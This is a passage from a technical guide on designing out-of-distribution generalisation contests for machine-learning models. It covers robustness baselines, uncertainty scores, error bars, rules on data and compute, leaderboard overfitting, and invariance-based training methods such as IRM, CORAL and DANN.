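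The baseline has to be fitted to real models. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions and fitted β to the 78 classifiers that had ordinary ImageNet training and no robustness technique. Before fitting the line, they converted each accuracy x to its logit, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

A straight line doesn't fit every test set. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and accuracy climbs steeply among more accurate models, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50. An organiser who selects examples that a particular model gets wrong will create a similar bend.

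### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if in-distribution accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern image networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first, varying the architecture, settings, training time and amount of data. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from the first dataset and on the second dataset, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

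They applied the probit transform to both accuracies. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$, its inverse, is the probit. On this scale the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The relation they looked for, with a slope a and an intercept b, is:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID})+b$$

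The table gives some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a later collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
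| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, networks trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it longer or adding more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) treats this as a useful property of effective robustness, since an entrant can't raise the score just by collecting more data of the same kind.

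Even with an R² of 0.99, small deviations from the line can decide the order of the leading entries in a contest, because those entries may be only a point or two apart. The R² is so high partly because the models in these plots range from very weak to very good.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which the line appears. There are two equally common classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, centred on yμ. A linear classifier with weights θ that draws its boundary midway between the clouds has this accuracy:

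$$\mathrm{acc}_{ID}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Putting the new values into the formula and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

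When the inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it. The last term is then close to zero, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. A model can deviate from this line if its training included information about Δ, for example through pretraining on other data. In this setting, positive effective robustness means that the model had information about the shift that the training set didn't supply.

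The formula also shows what is wrong with the baseline in the invented example. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, and the last two columns of the table below use the line with the slope these values give.

| Entry | OOD accuracy | Expected, "minus 12" | Effective robustness | Expected, slope 0.7 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 82 | −3 | 86 | −7 |
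| B | 77 | 70 | +7 | 74 | +3 |
| C | 59 | 48 | +11 | 57 | +2 |

With two equally common classes, the first baseline puts entry C's expected accuracy below the 50% that guessing would give. Under the second, an ordinary model with C's in-distribution accuracy loses only three points, so B overtakes C and comes first. Weak models have little accuracy to lose, so subtracting a fixed number of points to set the baseline makes them look better than they are, as does scoring by the gap.

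### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on the new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On CIFAR-10 photographs with ordinary Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, as their theory predicts.

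Accuracy can also rise on one kind of data while falling on the other. Colored MNIST is the extreme case, since the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training but fails in the test. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found milder versions in real data. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining raised accuracy slightly on the training hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

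The pattern was hard to see when Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical band because in-distribution accuracies were similar while OOD accuracies varied widely. They argue that earlier studies overlooked inverse relations by sampling models in this way. They also found inverse relations to some extent on four of five further datasets. But the range of in-distribution accuracy in the Camelyon17 experiment was narrow, and the trend became obvious only after they added models trained deliberately to rely on different features.

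*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy negative. It also proves a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under such conditions.

A strong correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy across a whole test set can also hide subsets where the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They searched for the subset of examples with the lowest correlation. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, so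 models that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on most of the new images. In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (below −0.3) had only 250 of 3,929 images.

A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for choosing the subset and for measuring the correlation. Random subsets still gave strong positive correlations, and the examples that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero. Some of the selected subsets also contain recognisable kinds of images, such as bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. But nobody knows in advance that a deployment would consist of those images, so the result is better evidence for publishing scores by group than for changing the overall ranking.

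An organiser should therefore plot the two accuracies for a range of ordinary models before using effective robustness. If the points don't follow a curve, neither β nor ρ has a clear value. A close fit is also a problem, because a contest with such a shift will rank entries largely as an ordinary test would. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks of this kind can't show whether a method has removed spurious correlations.

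### Scoring accuracy and uncertainty together

All the scores so far are for a model that answers every question alone. In medicine or driving, a model may be able to hand a case to a person when its uncertainty is high, and a good score should reward handing over the right cases. The Shifts Challenge, a competition on weather forecasting, translation and vehicle motion prediction, used such a score, the area under the error-retention curve (R-AUC). *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset and the score.

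Each prediction comes with an uncertainty score. The organiser ranks the predictions by this score and replaces the most uncertain one with the correct answer, as if an expert had taken over, which reduces its error to zero. The organiser then replaces the next most uncertain, and so on, and plots the average error over the whole dataset against the share of predictions not yet replaced.

Suppose two models have the same errors of 8, 4, 2 and 2 on the same four items. The first model assigns the highest uncertainty to the item with error 8 and the lowest to the items with error 2. The second ranks them in the reverse order.

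| Predictions kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the right order | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Uncertainty in reverse | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.625 |

The areas come from the trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines. For the first row it gives 0.25 × (4/2 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0/2) = 1.375. Lower is better, and a random order would give 2 on average. If $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the errors in order from the least uncertain prediction to the most uncertain, the whole calculation reduces to one formula:

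$$\text{R-AUC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(n-i+\tfrac12\right)e_i$$

Each error therefore counts in proportion to how sure the model was of that prediction relative to its others. With four items, an error on the surest prediction counts seven times as much as the same error on the least sure one.

A low R-AUC can come from small errors or from well-ordered uncertainty, and the score alone doesn't show which. A third model with errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1, ranked in the worst possible order, would score 1.3125 and beat the first model in the table. An organiser who wants to assess uncertainty should publish the average error next to the R-AUC.

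The score is also calculated as if the expert were always right, and it averages over every possible share of handovers, although a hospital might be able to pass on only 5% of its cases. For that situation, Malinin and colleagues add an F1 score. They count a prediction as acceptable if its error is small enough, and the F1 score measures how well the acceptable predictions match the 95% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty.

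R-AUC is calculated on in-distribution and shifted data together. In the weather task, the models train on tropical, dry and mild climates, and half of the evaluation data comes from snowy and polar ones. The baseline, an ensemble of ten models, had a root mean square temperature error of 1.52 degrees Celsius on the familiar climates and 2.37 on the new ones. But a model can be right about some polar days and wrong about an unusual tropical one, so its uncertainty should reflect the likely error in each case. Testing only whether it can tell polar days from tropical ones would not measure this.

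*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos et al., 2022) adapts the method to a later task, marking multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Such markings are usually scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's marking and the expert's. Because a higher Dice score is better, the paper uses the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. It also normalises the coefficient, because patients with more lesion tissue get higher Dice scores, which would make a hospital with sicker patients look like an easier domain.

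### Combining domains and adding error bars

Weighting the test domains equally is a sensible default when they stand for many unseen ones, because the number of images from each hospital or camera usually depends on how the data happened to be collected. If the organiser knows where people will use the model, weights that match that use are better. Scores in different units, such as accuracy on one task and degrees on another, need a common scale before they can be averaged.

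Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units but doesn't reflect how badly an entry fails. In the invented example, entry A comes first on three domains and last on one, so its average rank is 1.5, ahead of B's 1.75. A's average rank would be the same even if its accuracy on the domain where it came last were zero.

Every score also needs an error bar, and there are three sources of chance to consider. The first is the choice of test examples. Miller and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give a range for the true accuracy based on the number of correct answers and the number of examples. For a score without such a formula, an organiser can use the bootstrap, which means drawing many new test sets of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recomputing the score on each. *Better than Average* (2026) ranks ways of summarising uncertainty in image segmentation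 by a score computed on 500 bootstrap samples of each dataset and then averaged across datasets. The bootstrap also works for the worst-domain score, provided the organiser identifies the lowest-scoring domain again in each sample.

Both methods assume that examples are independent. Photographs from one camera-trap burst or patches from one tissue slide are nearly identical, so the organiser should resample whole bursts, slides or patients. Miller and colleagues found in a CIFAR-10 experiment that OOD accuracy varied more when the test set consisted of altered copies of fewer original images.

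The second source of uncertainty is the training run. Camelyon17 results vary widely even when only the random seed changes. To compare methods, the organiser should ask for several runs of each and publish the spread. The error bar for a single finished model is enough if the aim is just to pick one.

The third source, the choice of domains, is often the largest, and a contest with one test domain can't measure it. In the invented example, A leads B by two points on average. If each domain has 1,000 test images, the 95% interval for that lead is about ±1.7 points when only the random choice of images is counted, so A seems to be ahead. But A leads by 10, 9 and 9 points on three domains and trails by 20 on the fourth. If the four domains are a random sample of those where the model will be used, the 95% interval for its average lead is about ±23 points. The contest shows that A is better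 on average across these four domains, but it provides almost no evidence about which model would do better on a fifth.

Labelling a random sample from each new domain is expensive, but it is safer than estimating accuracy without labels. With 1,000 independent examples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that estimate accuracy without labels, for example from how confident a model is, on 29 datasets with 1,444 models. The methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

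### Choosing the score

The right score depends on what someone will do with the winning model or method.

| Purpose | Main score | Publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| A model for many new sites, where good results at one can make up for poor results at another | Mean over held-out domains | Accuracy on each domain |
| A model that has to serve every site or group | Worst-group accuracy | The size of each group and an interval for its accuracy |
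| A model for poor or varying image quality | Mean corruption error | The error for each corruption and severity |
| Research on whether a training method adds robustness | Effective and relative robustness | The plot behind the baseline, and both accuracies |
| A model that passes difficult cases to a person | R-AUC | The average error, and the error at the planned rate of handovers |

The table leaves out the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance because an entrant can improve it by doing worse on in-distribution data. Effective robustness has the same defect when used as a contest score, since an entrant who knew the baseline could look more robust by submitting a model with deliberately poor in-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness is therefore better suited to analysis after the contest.

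When a competition has two aims, a threshold is easier to understand than a weighted sum, although some physics competitions use composite scores. The organiser could rank entries by their mean and exclude any that score below 55% on any domain. In the invented example, this removes A, and B wins. The organiser has to announce the threshold before the contest opens, because anyone who sets it after seeing the results can choose the winner.

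## Deciding what entrants may use and how they may tune

The same test data and score can measure different things under different rules. If one team starts from a network trained on millions of web images and another trains from scratch, their ranking on unfamiliar photographs may reflect the pretraining more than anything else they did. The organiser has to decide what entrants may bring, what they may do with the test inputs, how much computing they may use, and how often and in what form they may submit.

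### Pretrained weights and extra data

Pretrained weights are network parameters already learned from other data. Few people would build an image classifier today without them, so a ranking of networks trained from scratch is of limited use to anyone choosing a model to deploy. But the earlier data may already include the conditions meant to be new in the test. For example, dim photographs don't test generalisation well if the network has already trained on thousands of them. The 2022 NICO Challenge made entrants train from scratch for this reason, as its organisers explained in NICO-official's *NO external data (including ImageNet) can be used* (2022). Entrants could still normalise their images with ImageNet's average pixel values, which contain no information about the test settings. In reply to Wild's *Can we use word embeddings?* (2022), however, the organisers ruled out numerical representations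 of words learned from outside text.

An organiser who allows pretrained weights can at least find out which ones each team used. According to UNICORN's *Submission to leaderboards*, the medical contest requires each entry to include a file listing its foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

Extra training data raises a similar problem, because the ranking then depends on data collection as well as on method. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on recognising manipulated faces in degraded images. The organisers supplied 1,000 training images and let teams add any public dataset. The fourth-placed team trained on 377,343 frames from 14 datasets. A company building a detector would do the same, which is a good reason to allow it. MillionTrees, a benchmark on finding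 trees in aerial images, has rules that help separate the effects of data and method. According to its *Submissions* page, standard entries use only the official data, and the leaderboard marks entries that use anything else as non-standard.

Bans on particular data are hard to enforce. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a Kaggle contest on spotting videos with swapped faces, allowed outside data but not YouTube data. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report that the organisers set a trap by adding the logos of YouTube deepfake channels to genuine videos only. A model that had learned to associate those logos with fakes would wrongly label these videos as fake.

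### Test inputs

Training on the unlabelled test inputs turns a contest into one of domain adaptation. One reason to allow it is that a hospital that buys a model usually has plenty of unlabelled scans, which such a method could use. But the results don't apply to a model that must work from the first scan. The organisers of NICO refused to allow it in a forum reply to lilei's *Can I include the unlabeled test dataset in the training set?* (2022), while the organisers of NICE, an image-captioning contest, allowed it in a forum reply to LiRuoxuan's *can we use the test data for training?* (2024).

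Banning training on the test inputs is not quite enough, because a model can also adapt to them while it predicts. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features by their mean and variance over a batch of images. If the network computes these statistics on a batch of dim test photographs, it partly corrects for the dimness without any further training. MillionTrees therefore requires networks to use the statistics computed during training. The competition platform DrivenData has a broader rule, quoted in jimking100's *Test Data Question*, that entrants must process each test example without information from the others. Neither rule excludes test-time augmentation, which means averaging a fixed model's predictions over altered copies of one input. The NICO organisers allowed it in their reply to vtddggg's *If we can use model ensemble or test-time augmentation?*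 (2022), but forbade any tuning of the model at that stage.

Another solution is to supply unlabelled data from the test domain separately, as WILDS does for six of its ten datasets. Researchers can then compare methods with and without this data while keeping the scored examples out of training.

### Computing power

A contest with no limit on computing power shows the best achievable result, but it favours entrants with large budgets, and the winning system may be too slow to use. The Deepfake Detection Challenge limited prediction time, giving each entry 90 hours on a single GPU to classify 10,000 ten-second clips, or about 32 seconds per clip. Most entries needed only about four seconds per clip. NICO limited training hardware, and accepted combinations of several models as long as one server with eight GPUs could train them.

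A third possibility is to limit model size. Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SF20K Competition 2025*, report on a contest in which models answered questions about short films. One track had no size limit, and the other required models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The team WXYZ won both, scoring 65.7% in the unlimited track and 48.7% in the small-model track. Ghermi and colleagues argue that good design can make up for size, since WXYZ's main model had 7 billion parameters and its unlimited entry beat a rival with 235 billion, which scored 65.3%. But that entry also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, and WXYZ's small-model entry, which didn't, scored 17 points lower. The second-placed team in the small-model track used GLM and GPT models through an online service, and Ghermi and colleagues don't explain how this met the limit. Organisers can't easily check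 that entries meet a size limit without running them.

### Predictions or code

Uploading predictions takes little effort for everyone and works with any software, but entrants hold the test inputs and can label them by hand. If teams submit code instead, the inputs stay secret and the organiser can enforce the computing limits, but some entries will fail for technical reasons. Facebook, which organised the Deepfake Detection Challenge, also entered a team of its own researchers, who were ineligible for prizes. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), their final entry is missing from the ranking because of run-time problems on the hidden test set. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports that the organisers of another deepfake contest asked 13 leading teams for their code, and only eight sent it.

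The NTIRE contest combined the two. The organisers released the test images without labels 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one set of predictions per team. They then ran the code of the seven leading teams on a second, secret test set, which added one more method of forgery and two more kinds of image degradation. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image. All seven teams scored lower on the secret set. The team with the highest score on the first set fell from 0.923 to 0.869 and came third, while the other six kept their order. Hopf and colleagues concluded that nobody had trained on the released images, which they could not have established without the second test.

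### Choosing a model without the test labels

Every entrant trains many models and has to choose one. This model selection includes choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), checkpoints (saved stages of training) and variants of the method. It is easy in ordinary machine learning, where a validation set comes from the same distribution as the test data, but an entrant facing an unknown domain has no such set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three model selection procedures in DomainBed, the software and experiments they used to compare nine training methods.

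1. **Training-domain validation.** Split each training domain into a large part and a small part. Train on the large parts, pool the small ones, and choose the model that is most accurate on the pool. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** For each setting, train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and measure accuracy on it. Average the results, choose the best setting, and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are like random draws from one population of domains.
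3. **Oracle selection.** Choose the model that is most accurate on labelled data from the test domain. This assumes that the entrant has labels which, by the definition of the problem, they should not have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they restricted it. They allowed each training method 20 queries, one per hyperparameter setting, and trained all models for the same number of steps so that no one could use the test labels to decide when to stop training.

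The choice of procedure matters most on Colored MNIST, a dataset of digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. The table compares ordinary training (ERM) with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks features that have the same relation to the label in every training domain. The first two score columns are averages over three tests, each with a different domain held out. The last two are for only the domain where the colours are reversed.

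| Selection | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

ERM and IRM tie with training-domain validation, but IRM leads by almost 12 points with oracle tuning. Nearly all of that lead comes from the domain with reversed colours. When that domain is held out, the colour rule beats the shape rule on both the training and validation images, so validation favours models that follow colour, and these fail the test. At least one of the 20 settings for IRM produced a model that largely ignored colour, but an entrant could not have relied on finding it without test labels. The oracle score therefore shows what IRM can learn with the right settings. Comparing oracle-tuned IRM with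 ERM tuned on the training domains would give IRM a lead of 18 points.

Leave-one-domain-out does badly here for another reason. When the test domain has 10% of its colours swapped, the two training domains have 20% and 90% swapped. A model trained on either of them learns a colour rule that is right on only 10% or 20% of the other. A model that has learned almost nothing scores about 50%, so the procedure selects it instead. This fits the results: ERM scored 46.0% on that test domain when tuned this way, compared with 72.7% when tuned by training-domain validation.

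On the other six datasets the procedure matters much less. ERM averages 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle. The largest difference is on a set of camera-trap pictures, where the oracle adds 5.5 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings, and that researchers should label oracle results as such. An organiser can help by setting aside further labelled domains for validation, as WILDS does. For seven of its datasets, WILDS also provides a validation set from the training distribution. MillionTrees forbids entrants from adding the validation data to the training set once they have chosen their settings. This keeps entries comparable but prevents entrants from training on some of the labelled data. *Rules for the Experimental Protocol*, from the graph-data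 benchmark OGB, has the same rule with one exception. When the task is to predict a year's collaborations between authors from those of earlier years, entrants may train on the validation labels after fixing their settings.

### Tuning to the public leaderboard

When a public leaderboard uses data from the test domain, each submission gives contestants information about that domain. This feedback helps them catch bugs and learn which ideas work under the shift, but they can also exploit it without learning anything about the task.

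Suppose the public score comes from 1,000 examples with two equally common labels, and an entrant submits 100 sets of random guesses. Each set scores 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The entrant keeps the sets that scored above 50%, reverses every guess in those that scored below, and takes a majority vote on each example. The result will score about 60% on the public examples but only 50% on the private ones. With 500 random sets, the public score would be about 71%. An honest entrant who keeps every small change that raises the public score also overfits to the public examples, but more slowly.

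*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from a Kaggle contest that included number puzzles. A model that scored 0.856 on the public leaderboard scored 0.832 on the private one. The author's best private entry scored 0.860 but was only in the middle of their public results, so choosing by public score would have discarded it. The training and test puzzles came from the same generator, so this happened without any intended distribution shift.

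Organisers can restrict feedback in several ways. CodaLab's *PRINCE Out-of-distribution Generalization Challenge @ ECML-PKDD* (2022) gave feedback only on a validation subset, then carried over each team's best entry and accepted up to two more for the final test. The skin-image archive ISIC ran a contest with no feedback on the test set. One entrant complained, in *Why is it mandatory to upload a PDF file during submission?*, that they couldn't tell which of their approaches was best. The reply was that the validation score was there to catch bugs, and that fitting it might lower the test result.

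For OOD generalisation, withholding whole domains is more useful than withholding individual examples. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) describes a contest whose public test set had videos from 6 of the 13 video generators and 10 of the 21 sources of real footage. The private set had all of them. Entrants saw their score for each public source, but not the source's name, and got no feedback on the rest. The public videos also counted towards the final result, which is a drawback.

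### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Overfitting to the leaderboard is only one possible reason for a team to fall in the final ranking. In the search benchmark described in *MS MARCO* (2021), the system that ranked first on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average across resamples of 45 private queries. Chance could explain that drop because there were so few private queries.

In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020, a change in the data was the more important cause of the lower accuracy on the hidden test set. The most accurate model on the public test set classified 82.56% of the videos correctly, while the eventual winner classified 65.18% of the hidden videos correctly. These were different models, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure how much any single entry's accuracy fell. The winner had been fourth on the public leaderboard,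 and the entries that finished second to fifth had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

The public set had 4,000 clips that the organisers had made with actors absent from the training data. The hidden set had 10,000 clips, half of them made in a similar way and half from the internet. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.693. Dolhansky and colleagues give the results for both halves:

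| Team, in final order | Public rank | Log loss, all hidden clips | Contest-made clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

These teams did well on new contest-made clips, so they had probably not mainly overfitted the leaderboard. On the internet clips, they did hardly better than always predicting 50%, except NTechLab, which did slightly worse. Most of the loss therefore came from the shift to internet videos.

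NTechLab was the best of the top five on contest-made clips and the worst on internet clips. Across the submitted models, however, Dolhansky and colleagues found that those that scored well on one kind of video tended to score well on the other, and that good public and private scores also tended to occur together. NTechLab's result therefore doesn't show that skill on one kind harms skill on the other, since an entry that was poor on both would not have reached the top five. The five final scores also lie within 0.01 of each other, so their order means little.

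### The SF20K competition

In SF20K, teams could submit three sets of answers a day during the public phase and one set for the final ranking. The final questions were about films released between July and October 2025, while the contest was running, so that models could not have learned about them beforehand. These are the results in the unlimited track:

| Team, in final order | Public films | New films |
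|---|---|---|
| WXYZ | 49.0% | 65.7% |
| sudook | 53.1% | 65.3% |
| BASELINE | 40.8% | 59.8% |
| R&T | 55.9% | 58.5% |
| eg | 46.6% | 53.5% |

R&T fell from first place to fourth. Ghermi and colleagues treat this as evidence that the design worked against overfitting, and R&T had compared many models and subtitle versions on the public questions. But all five teams, including R&T, scored higher on the new films. The new questions may have been easier, or teams may have improved their systems before the final phase. R&T gained 2.6 points and WXYZ gained 16.7, but we can't tell from the two columns alone how much of that difference comes from overfitting by R&T and how much from late improvement by WXYZ. Scoring each team's final system on the public films as well would have helped to separate the two.

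### Rules to publish before the launch

- Which pretrained models and outside data teams may use, and how they must declare them.
- Whether teams may train on unlabelled test inputs, and whether a model may use other test inputs while it predicts.
- The limits on hardware, time and model size, for training and for prediction.
- Whether teams submit predictions or code, and what happens to code that fails to run.
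- Which labelled data teams may use to choose their settings, and whether they may train on it afterwards.
- How many scored submissions each phase allows, which data each score uses, and how many final entries a team may choose.
- Which checks the organiser will run on the leading entries, and what would disqualify one.

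## Training for invariance, compared with ordinary training

An entrant with training data from several domains can learn from how they differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of telling cows from camels. Suppose 80% of the cow photographs from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong, but it varies, so it may be much weaker elsewhere. The link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" is the same in both countries. Ordinary training (ERM) pools the photographs, discarding where each came from, and uses any link that lowers the average error. Training for invariance tries to keep only the links that are equally strong in every training domain, in the hope that they also hold in new ones.

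*Rethinking GA2Ms* attributes links that change between domains to a hidden variable correlated with both the label and some of the features. For example, a country's farming could affect both how many cows there are and what they stand on. Nobody can check beforehand that a link that is stable in the training domains will hold in the next one, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that methods assume different kinds of stability.

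The methods below all divide a network into a part φ that computes features from the input and a classifier w that makes a prediction from them. $R_d(w\circ\phi)$ is the average loss in training domain d. When the domains are the same size, ERM minimises the sum of these losses.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible for every training domain at once:

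$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

The condition fails if the features include grass, because the best classifier for the second country then relies on grass more than the best one for the first. If the features describe only the animal's shape, the same classifier is best in both countries.

Each condition is an optimisation problem of its own, so this version is hard to train. The practical version fixes the classifier at w = 1 and adds a gradient penalty:

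$$\min_{\phi}\sum_d\Big(R_d(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R_d(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss in domain d changes when all the model's outputs are scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero, a small rescaling barely changes that loss. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

A small regression problem from the same paper makes this concrete. The task is to predict Y from $X_1$, which is one of its causes, and $X_2$, which is one of its effects:

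$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

The variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. These are the best weights for each domain:

| Inputs used | Best weights when σ² = 10 | Best weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only $X_1$ on its own has the same best weight in both domains. But adding $X_2$ reduces the mean squared error during training from 10 and 20 in the two domains to about 0.9 in each, so ERM on the pooled data puts a weight of 0.94 on $X_2$. If $X_2$ is 100 higher in a new domain for some unrelated reason, ERM's predictions are off by about 94.

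Solving the penalised problem for several values of λ gives the following:

| λ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Mean squared error in training | Squared error added if $X_2$ rises by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 8,800 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 5.2 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 9.2 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 11.9 | 130 |
| Exact invariance | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

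As λ increases, the penalty moves the solution towards the invariant one, but slowly, because the penalty is almost flat around it. Even with λ at 10,000, some weight remains on $X_2$. Robustness also reduces accuracy in the training domains, so an entrant who chose λ using validation data from those domains would choose zero, which is the same as ERM.

### Matching features across domains

CORAL (correlation alignment) and domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use a different notion of stability. They try to make the features themselves look alike in every domain, whatever the labels. CORAL compares their means and covariances. If $\mu_d$ is the average feature vector in domain d and $C_d$ the covariance matrix, its objective is, up to constants:

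$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2+\|C_d-C_{d'}\|_F^2\Big)$$

If one hospital's slides are darker than another's, a feature that responds to darkness has a different average at each hospital. The penalty pushes the network towards features whose averages are similar across hospitals.

DANN trains a second network c to tell from the features which domain an example came from. With $L_d$ for the loss of c on domain d, the objective is:

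$$\min_{\phi,w}\,\max_{c}\,\sum_d\Big(R_d(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,L_d(c\circ\phi)\Big)$$

At each step the domain classifier c learns to recognise the domains better, while the feature extractor φ changes to make this harder. In practice, a gradient reversal layer makes φ change in this way by flipping the sign of the gradient that passes back to it from c. If c can do no better than guess, the features carry no information about the domain that c could use. Developers have also applied the technique to detecting dividing cells on microscope slides.

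Both methods can remove useful features. Suppose tumour appears in half of one hospital's tissue patches and a tenth of another's. A feature that detects tumour perfectly then has a different distribution in each hospital, so both methods penalise it. The class-conditional version of DANN avoids this by comparing only examples with the same label. Matching does even worse on the regression problem above. $X_1$ has a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, and no weighted combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has the same variance in both, so exact matching would leave nothing to predict from.

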